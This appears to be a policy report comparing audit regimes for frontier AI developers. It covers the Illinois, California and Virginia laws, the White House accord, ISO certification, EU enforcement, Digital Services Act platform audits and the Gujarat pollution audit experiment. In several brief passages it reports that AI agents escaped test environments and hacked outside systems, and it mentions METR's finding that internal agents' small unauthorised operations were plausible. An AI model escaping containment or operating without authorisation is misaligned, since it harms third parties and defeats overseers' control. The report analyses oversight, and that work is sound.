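The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These thresholds and most of the Act's disclosure duties match those of California's SB 53. A company that crosses the thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Other parts of the Act take effect on January 1, 2027.

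| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and disclosure, and a detailed assessment of its internal controls |
| Auditor | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
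| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act |
| Security | The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises |
| Report | Material deviations and the reasons for them, recommendations, methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature |
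| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy on the company's website within 30 days of receiving the report |
| Retention | The company keeps the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The text of Illinois SB 315 limits the auditor's verdict on compliance to one section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, false statements and redactions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, instead describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are outside the audited section. The framework must cover how the company handles incidents, so an auditor would check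 whether the company followed its own procedure, but would not have to check whether it told the state in time. Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer might not have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

The company will write most of the criteria for its own audit. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting risk thresholds and securing model weights, and the auditor then checks whether staff did what the framework describes. A developer that promises little will pass more easily, as under the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed. The required assessment of internal controls partly makes up for this, because it must cover how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. An auditor could therefore report that an executive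 responsible for safety had no real power to delay a release, even if the company never promised that power in its framework.

The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". If a company promised to get an expert's written comments before approving a model but received them a day late, auditors might disagree about whether the delay was serious enough to report as a deviation.

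The Act gives auditors a right of access to "materials" but does not mention interviews, although Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks auditors need access to people most. An auditor could reasonably argue that accepted auditing practice, which the Act requires, includes questioning staff. Employees who talk to an auditor would have some protection. The whistleblower section covers reports to state and federal authorities and to certain colleagues, but not to auditors. However, the Act also amends an older law to ban retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation in good faith, no matter whom they tell. An engineer who told the auditor that colleagues had skipped a test required by the framework would probably be protected, but one who described a dangerous practice that broke no rule might not be.

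The company redacts the report before publishing it, on much the same grounds as under SB 53 and with the same duty to explain the redactions. The Act requires the company to send only the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, although Cooley says the state receives the audit report. If either asks to see the report, the company can make the same redactions. The next year's auditor would be better placed than the state to object to them, because auditors can see the unredacted versions and check compliance with the redaction rules.

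The Act's independence rules are short, and the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits, which METR has accepted from AI companies, would count. The Act also does not stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, or an auditor from applying for a job at the company during the audit.

The maximum fine for skipping a first audit is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their second assurance level to cost. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter companies more, since anyone could see that no report had appeared. But the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30 days for publication start only when the company receives the report, so a slow audit could delay publication without an obvious breach.

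An honest report can also cost the company money, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, though only the attorney general can sue over it. Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by revealing weak governance or gaps between policy and practice, and recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege in their audits. Lawyers may reasonably protect their advice to a company, but if they also tried to withhold ordinary decision records from the auditor, the company would have to explain why those records were not "reasonably necessary".

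Developers may eventually be able to replace the state audit with a federal one. Under the Act, the emergency management agency must designate federal rules that companies can follow instead, but only if those rules require outside audits at least as strict as the state's.

### Rules for auditors in California

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a process for recognising expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of auditors.

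SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether their operations or management depend on the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor that misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity.

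No developer has to use one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Companies do have one legal reason to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

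An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has no commission and focuses on who is fit to assess AI, leaving open what a safe developer should do. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards, which could still include some of the outside criteria that Brundage and colleagues found missing.

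AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, starting January 1, 2029. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm hired to check a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably have to register. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably wouldn't count, because they assess an argument about risk rather than compliance with a statute.

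The California rules on independence are much more detailed than those in Illinois.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No |
| May an auditor check controls it designed or operated? | Not addressed | No |
| May audit staff negotiate for a job with the company during the audit? | Not addressed | No |
| May a former employee of the company audit it? | Not addressed | Not within 12 months, if they had an important role in the work under audit |
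| Must the report list what the auditor could not examine? | No, only the methods and the kinds of information reviewed | Yes |
| Who receives the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The company |

In a covered audit, the ban on job negotiations would prohibit discussions like the one at Anthropic in 2026, when a member of METR's team talked with the company about a role during the assessment. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. Lawmakers dropped that restriction, so an auditor can now join the company as soon as the audit ends.

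Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The Government Operations Agency can investigate complaints about other auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, which would let investigators re-examine old audits.

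To register under the two California laws, an auditor submits its contact details, certifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates this process by describing it as state licensing. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified at hearings on both measures.

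Illinois's requirement to hire an auditor begins a year before California's register opens, and Illinois has no register of its own. Unless California designates some verification organisations early, companies will choose the first auditors under SB 315 without a public list of qualified firms.

### Virginia's study

Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to recognise verification organisations. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) requires a legislative commission on technology to assess whether a framework for them is feasible. The commission must consider how to measure risk, what standards exist and what the scheme would cost. It will examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

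The law passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the idea. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provided $25,000 for the work, less than a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for auditing one developer. The report was due on November 1, 2026, but the commission had apparently not published it by early December.

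### The White House accord

The White House released its accord on September 29, 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, where other reports name SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to turn it into binding rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

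Each company made four commitments:

- to have an internal team monitor its models for risks and deal with those it finds;
- to establish internal controls;
- to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work;
- to have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on dates after meeting the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

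| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

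Awkwardly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This could be useful if the auditor helps expose vague standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor that helps write the standards may later have to judge its own work, which California's AB 1405 would prohibit in a covered audit.

The board committee may also meet too early to learn much. Brundage and colleagues expect even the lightest audit to take a few weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired on December 31 might have little to report by January 31. The companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

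The accord's published commitments also set no common criterion, so each company can be judged against standards it wrote itself. They do not require anyone to publish the results or name the auditor. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

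None of the six appears to have publicly named an auditor to meet the December deadline. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The accord allows "auditors or evaluators", so OpenAI could argue that it had already complied. But those agreements cover narrow subjects, such as one training run, and none covers the company's safety controls as a whole. Anthropic could make a similar argument about METR, whose November assessment concerned the speed of AI research.

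Outsiders will be able to see whether the promised roadmap is announced, but they will know whether a company has hired an auditor or held a committee meeting only if the company or the White House discloses it. Even the auditor's contract and the minutes of the meeting would show only that the process had begun.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Some companies already pay accredited firms to audit their AI management against ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Accreditation means a separate body has checked the certifying firm's competence and impartiality.

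An auditor looks for evidence that the company assesses its AI risks, assigns responsibility for them, conducts internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. These questions concern how the company is run, so the audit is closer to the subject of this report than a test of a model would be. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and IBM's Granite models have been through a certification audit.

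A certificate is evidence that a management system met the standard's requirements when the auditors examined it. It applies only within a stated scope, so a reader needs to know whether that scope includes research models or only commercial products. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could follow a careful procedure, accept a danger that most outsiders would reject, and still keep its certificate.

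A certificate also does not show that a company has any particular safeguard, because a management standard can require companies to consider a safeguard without requiring them to adopt it. For example, a customer who saw only IBM's certificate would not learn that Granite lacked a mechanism for detecting the content it generates.

An ISO certificate could serve as partial evidence in an Illinois audit, because a developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards. It could not replace the audit, because the auditor must check the developer's own promises about catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while the findings behind an ISO certificate can stay private.

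Desai argues for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the accord's signatories had to use accredited auditors. She also praises a new service that combines an established security examination with a certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. The main American accountancy body offers the service with the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors.

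The argument for accreditation serves commercial interests, but accreditation would give outsiders a way to challenge an incompetent or biased auditor, which neither the accord nor SB 315 provides. The requirements could favor firms with long experience of compliance work and exclude small research groups that understand the models better. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's skills. An accredited lead auditor could hire METR or Apollo as a specialist, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but it would then have to answer for work it might not fully understand.

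### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can examine an AI developer without waiting for the company to choose an auditor. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

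A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also request the reports that developers of the most capable models write under the EU's Code of Practice, including their account of how they decided to go ahead. Any outside experts it appointed would work for the Commission, which would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in the American arrangements. Other conflicts would remain because many qualified experts have worked for the companies or hope to.

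The first serious test may come soon. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

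Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model on sale but might struggle to investigate an accident during its development, when a company's internal controls may matter most. Illinois's SB 315 is clearer on this point. It requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use and an annual auditor to check that the developer follows it. The auditor reports on compliance but cannot order the company to do anything.

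Commission investigators would look for breaches of EU law after a known incident, while an annual auditor is supposed to find weak controls before they cause one. The investigations could still produce the kind of evidence that voluntary assessors have found hardest to get, such as records of who approved a test environment and who knew it was unsafe.

### Arguments over the design of audit laws

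*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), by Miranda Bogen and two co-authors, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

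A similar objection applies to SB 315, whose safety duties concern catastrophic risk. The Act, like California's law, limits this to mass casualties or enormous property damage caused in a few specified ways, such as through weapons or cyberattacks. An auditor could give a developer a clean report without considering discrimination, or whether its chatbot makes vulnerable users emotionally dependent. But the narrow scope makes audits easier to staff, since covering every harm each year would require many more specialists, and there are already too few.

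Bogen also told the technology newsletter The Deep View that outside assessors "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists the tools she meant: standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she said, assessments could become a "checkbox exercise".

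The Illinois Act meets some of these conditions. The public learns of material deviations unless the company redacts them, and the auditor must examine whether responsible managers have real authority. But the auditor only recommends improvements, and the Act does not directly order the company to adopt them. The attorney general can sue a company that keeps breaking its framework, but the company could rewrite the framework to allow the same conduct, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The accord's published terms leave the response to a bad finding to the company's own staff and board committee.

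AI companies have made several proposals of their own. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators similar access at Anthropic and its rivals. Demis Hassabis wants a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

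Under Musk's plan, the testers would have plenty of expertise, but each would profit from a competitor's failure, or might be lenient with a rival that would soon be testing the tester's own models. A standards body would avoid that direct conflict and could apply the same criteria to every company. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and who could overrule it. The brokerage regulator can fine firms and expel them from the industry. An AI body without such powers would have to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

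OpenAI now decides which documents and employees each assessor may use. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to embed evaluators could limit that discretion if the law specified their access. If it required only that evaluators be present, the arrangements OpenAI announced in November might already satisfy it. OpenAI's support for the Act is encouraging, but the wording on access and publication would matter more than the requirement to embed evaluators.

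Companies that support audits may also want one national law instead of several state laws. Newsom and major AI companies were pressing Congress for national standards when he signed the California bills, according to MLex (2026). A single law would spare developers duplicate audits and could apply stronger rules across the country, but it could replace the Illinois requirement with something weaker. Federal legislation was stalled in September, and MLex expected other states to follow California's example in 2027.

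## How the cases compare and what limits them

The table sets out the main assessments of AI developers, including two arrangements that have not yet produced a verdict.

| Case and examiner | Who chose and paid them | What they saw | Criterion | Who controlled publication | Verdict | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025: university researchers | Chose themselves; some of their centres have partnerships with Google and IBM | Public documents and companies' answers | 100 indicators they wrote | The researchers | Average of 41 out of 100 | New disclosures in 2024, some later withdrawn |
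| AI Safety Index, July 2026: seven outside experts | The Future of Life Institute chose them; they volunteered | Public documents, press reports and survey answers | 37 indicators the institute selected | The institute | C+ to F | None known |
| Twelve safety frameworks, 2025: SaferAI | Chose themselves | The frameworks' text | 65 criteria based on practice in other industries | The researchers | 8% to 34% | None known |
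| White House pledges, 2025: Wang and colleagues | Chose themselves | What 16 companies had published | The companies' pledges | The researchers | Average of 53% | None known |
| OpenAI's board decision, 2024: WilmerHale | Two new directors chose the firm; OpenAI was the client | Over 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | None published | OpenAI | Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" | The board endorsed Altman and restored his seat |
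| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: METR | Anthropic agreed to the review; METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies | Survey questions, private notes and answers | Whether the evidence supported the claim | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Right conclusion, inadequate reasoning | METR expected two corrections |
| Internal AI agents at four companies, early 2026: METR | Each company agreed to take part | Internal models and unpublished answers | METR's own question about unauthorised operation | METR, but companies could redact or withdraw | Small unauthorised operations were plausible | None known |
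| Pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026: METR | Anthropic gave access and free computing credits, but no fee | Internal records and about 15 interviews | No pass mark; METR estimated a rate | METR for conclusions, Anthropic for confidential evidence | About twice the earlier pace | None known |
| OpenAI's training, tests and monitoring, from November 2026: Apollo, METR and Transluce | OpenAI chose them; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, records and staff | A subject fixed in each agreement | The assessors, subject to redaction | None yet | None yet |
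| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer's framework and the Act's disclosure rules | The developer, which may redact | None yet | The state can seek fines for breaches |

### Access and freedom to publish

Assessors who work from public evidence can publish whatever they like, but they can verify very little. The Transparency Index had no training logs to consult when IBM's figures for training one of its models were inconsistent. Assessors with private evidence can check more, but the company has some control over what readers learn. WilmerHale probably had the fullest record of any assessor in the table, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. METR could publish its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative.

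Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between relying on public documents and getting deeper access. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Deeper access usually comes through individually negotiated contracts. Outsiders seldom see the terms, and the developer can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

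Companies can set these terms because they can refuse access altogether. Courts can compel testimony, as in Musk's lawsuit. Illinois will require audits but let developers redact the published reports.

Voluntary access also gives an uneven picture of the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all shown assessors unpublished evidence, but no assessor in the table has seen anything comparable from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. METR has published more detailed criticism of Anthropic than of any other developer, largely because Anthropic gave it access. Ranking companies by the number of faults assessors found would therefore penalise the most open one.

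### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Every assessor with deep access depends on the company, if only for permission to come back. Some of the best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. An audit firm could not examine the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar dishonest auditors. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements themselves would cost.

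Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real work;
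- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of plants from both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
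|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, across all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors had been inventing readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

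Gujarat's old system resembles the one Illinois will introduce, in which the developer hires and pays its auditor. The experiment suggests that written conflict-of-interest rules may not be enough. Under a comparable reform, AI developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors and use the fund to pay them and a second team that repeats some of their work.

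The size of the effect in Gujarat probably does not carry over to AI audits. No public evidence shows that any assessor in the table invented data, so there may be less dishonesty to remove. METR depends on Anthropic more for access than for money, and a central fund would only address the money. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations have examined an AI developer from inside.

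An auditor's work is also easier to repeat when it measures things that can be observed directly. A second team could rerun a developer's cyberattack tests or check the dates on its release approvals. It would struggle to reproduce a judgement that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals, because two competent teams could honestly disagree.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who checks its compliance with duties on matters such as content moderation, advertising and the protection of children. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or stay for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the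 report, with redactions if necessary.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the main auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| | Reports of 2024 | Reports of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
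| Positive opinions with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

The improvement is uncertain. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulated all 19 reports from the first round, and by its figures outright breaches were only about 3% of the verdicts auditors reached. This differs from the other count of the same reports by more than the year's improvement, probably because the two counts classify partial compliance differently. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied each opinion to every duty in that article, which may exaggerate the change.

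The audits uncovered errors in what platforms had told the public. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to the online fashion retailer's internal data and got different figures from those in Zalando's transparency report. Deloitte also found that Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it had received about illegal products. YouTube's auditor found that the service had been late in sending 14% of its explanations for removing or restricting content to the EU's public database. An institutional audit of an AI developer should find discrepancies like these, which an index based on public documents usually cannot find.

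Access did not guarantee a good check, however. X's transparency report listed 19,828 actions by automated moderation, but the public database contained no entries in which X reported using automation. X's auditor still found that the company had met its duty to submit entries. Zornetta and other researchers spotted the contradiction by comparing the two public sources.

Critics object most to what auditors left out. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might hold contrary evidence, but Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding a conclusion and thinks an investigation makes an audit more important. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of platforms' algorithms, although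 much of the risk may come from the algorithms that choose what users see.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested the same legal duties in inconsistent ways. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which work best when a system stays the same after the auditor leaves. The paper proposes using simulated accounts to see what platforms actually do. It cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for choosing 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked this explanation only against TikTok's documentation could miss that it was false.

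X's second audit shows how a platform can benefit from choosing its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reported nine breaches and was the only auditor to fault a platform's management of broad social risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations on those risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired the accounting firm BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). BDO reported no breaches of individual duties but gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The law allowed X to change auditors, though there is no proof that it did so to get this result.

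It will soon be easier to judge how far this experience applies to AI developers. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must undergo these audits. Hajdari gives the compliance deadline as the end of November 2026, but Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027. Most services designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so OpenAI's may appear in late 2027. The audit will cover ChatGPT's effects on users and society, but will probably reveal little about how OpenAI decides to release a model.

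The criticism about skipped duties applies directly to AI developers. If their auditors adopted the same practice, they could withhold a conclusion about the controls that failed when a model escaped because the escape was under investigation. The criticism of shallow testing applies less to METR or Apollo, which specialise in testing models, than to an accounting firm working alone. AI auditors will probably find it harder to settle on criteria, because the Digital Services Act sets dozens of specific duties and no comparable list exists for controlling advanced AI.

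### Limits that remain with good access

Access to a company's records does not help auditors check things the company never recorded. Deloitte could not reach a verdict on LinkedIn's main transparency report because the company had no documented inventory of the systems and processes behind the report, and these systems and processes were too complex for Deloitte to design another test. Booking.com's auditors reached no conclusion on 30 of the 80 duties that applied to the company. An AI developer's executives could approve a model in a conversation that nobody recorded. An assessor could interview the executives, but terms like Apollo's at OpenAI would limit what the assessor could publish.

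Auditors also depend on the company to tell them what exists. X told FTI that it had assessed risks from its use of data in a separate document, but never gave FTI that document. FTI at least knew to ask for it, whereas an auditor who had never heard of an internal model would not know to request its test results. A sample that the auditor chooses from complete logs is therefore better evidence than documents that managers have selected. EU rules forbid platforms from interfering with the choice of sample, and a similar rule would suit AI audits, though it would not help if the company left a system out of the logs.

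Staff may behave better while an assessor is watching. Plants in the Gujarat experiment knew their audit dates in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the plants could have run their pollution controls specially for the visit. An embedded assessor who stays for months may see more ordinary behaviour, but staff could still write more careful messages or move an awkward discussion elsewhere. Records from before the assessment avoid most of this problem, and unannounced checks reduce it.

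Even when the law is fixed, a company has some control over the standard it is audited against. In its audit of Facebook, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation and used Meta's definitions where the law was vague. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta defined this as at least seven violations in a year, and the first penalty was a 24-hour block. AI developers have more control because they can rewrite most of their own promises between audits.

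Even if every company opened its files, there would still be too few people qualified to audit them. Albert found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the first 19 platform audits. The independence rules exclude firms that have recently done other work for a platform, which shrinks the pool further. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it lost its independence or its access, few organisations could replace it, and a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies.

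Finally, a company can usually ignore the verdict. In 2026, Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing to verify ages across the site, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub still refused. The Commission can fine a platform, but it has to establish the breach itself. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, which helps explain why more honest audits led to less pollution. None of the assessors who have examined AI developers can stop a release or impose a fine, and the auditors in Illinois will not be able to either.
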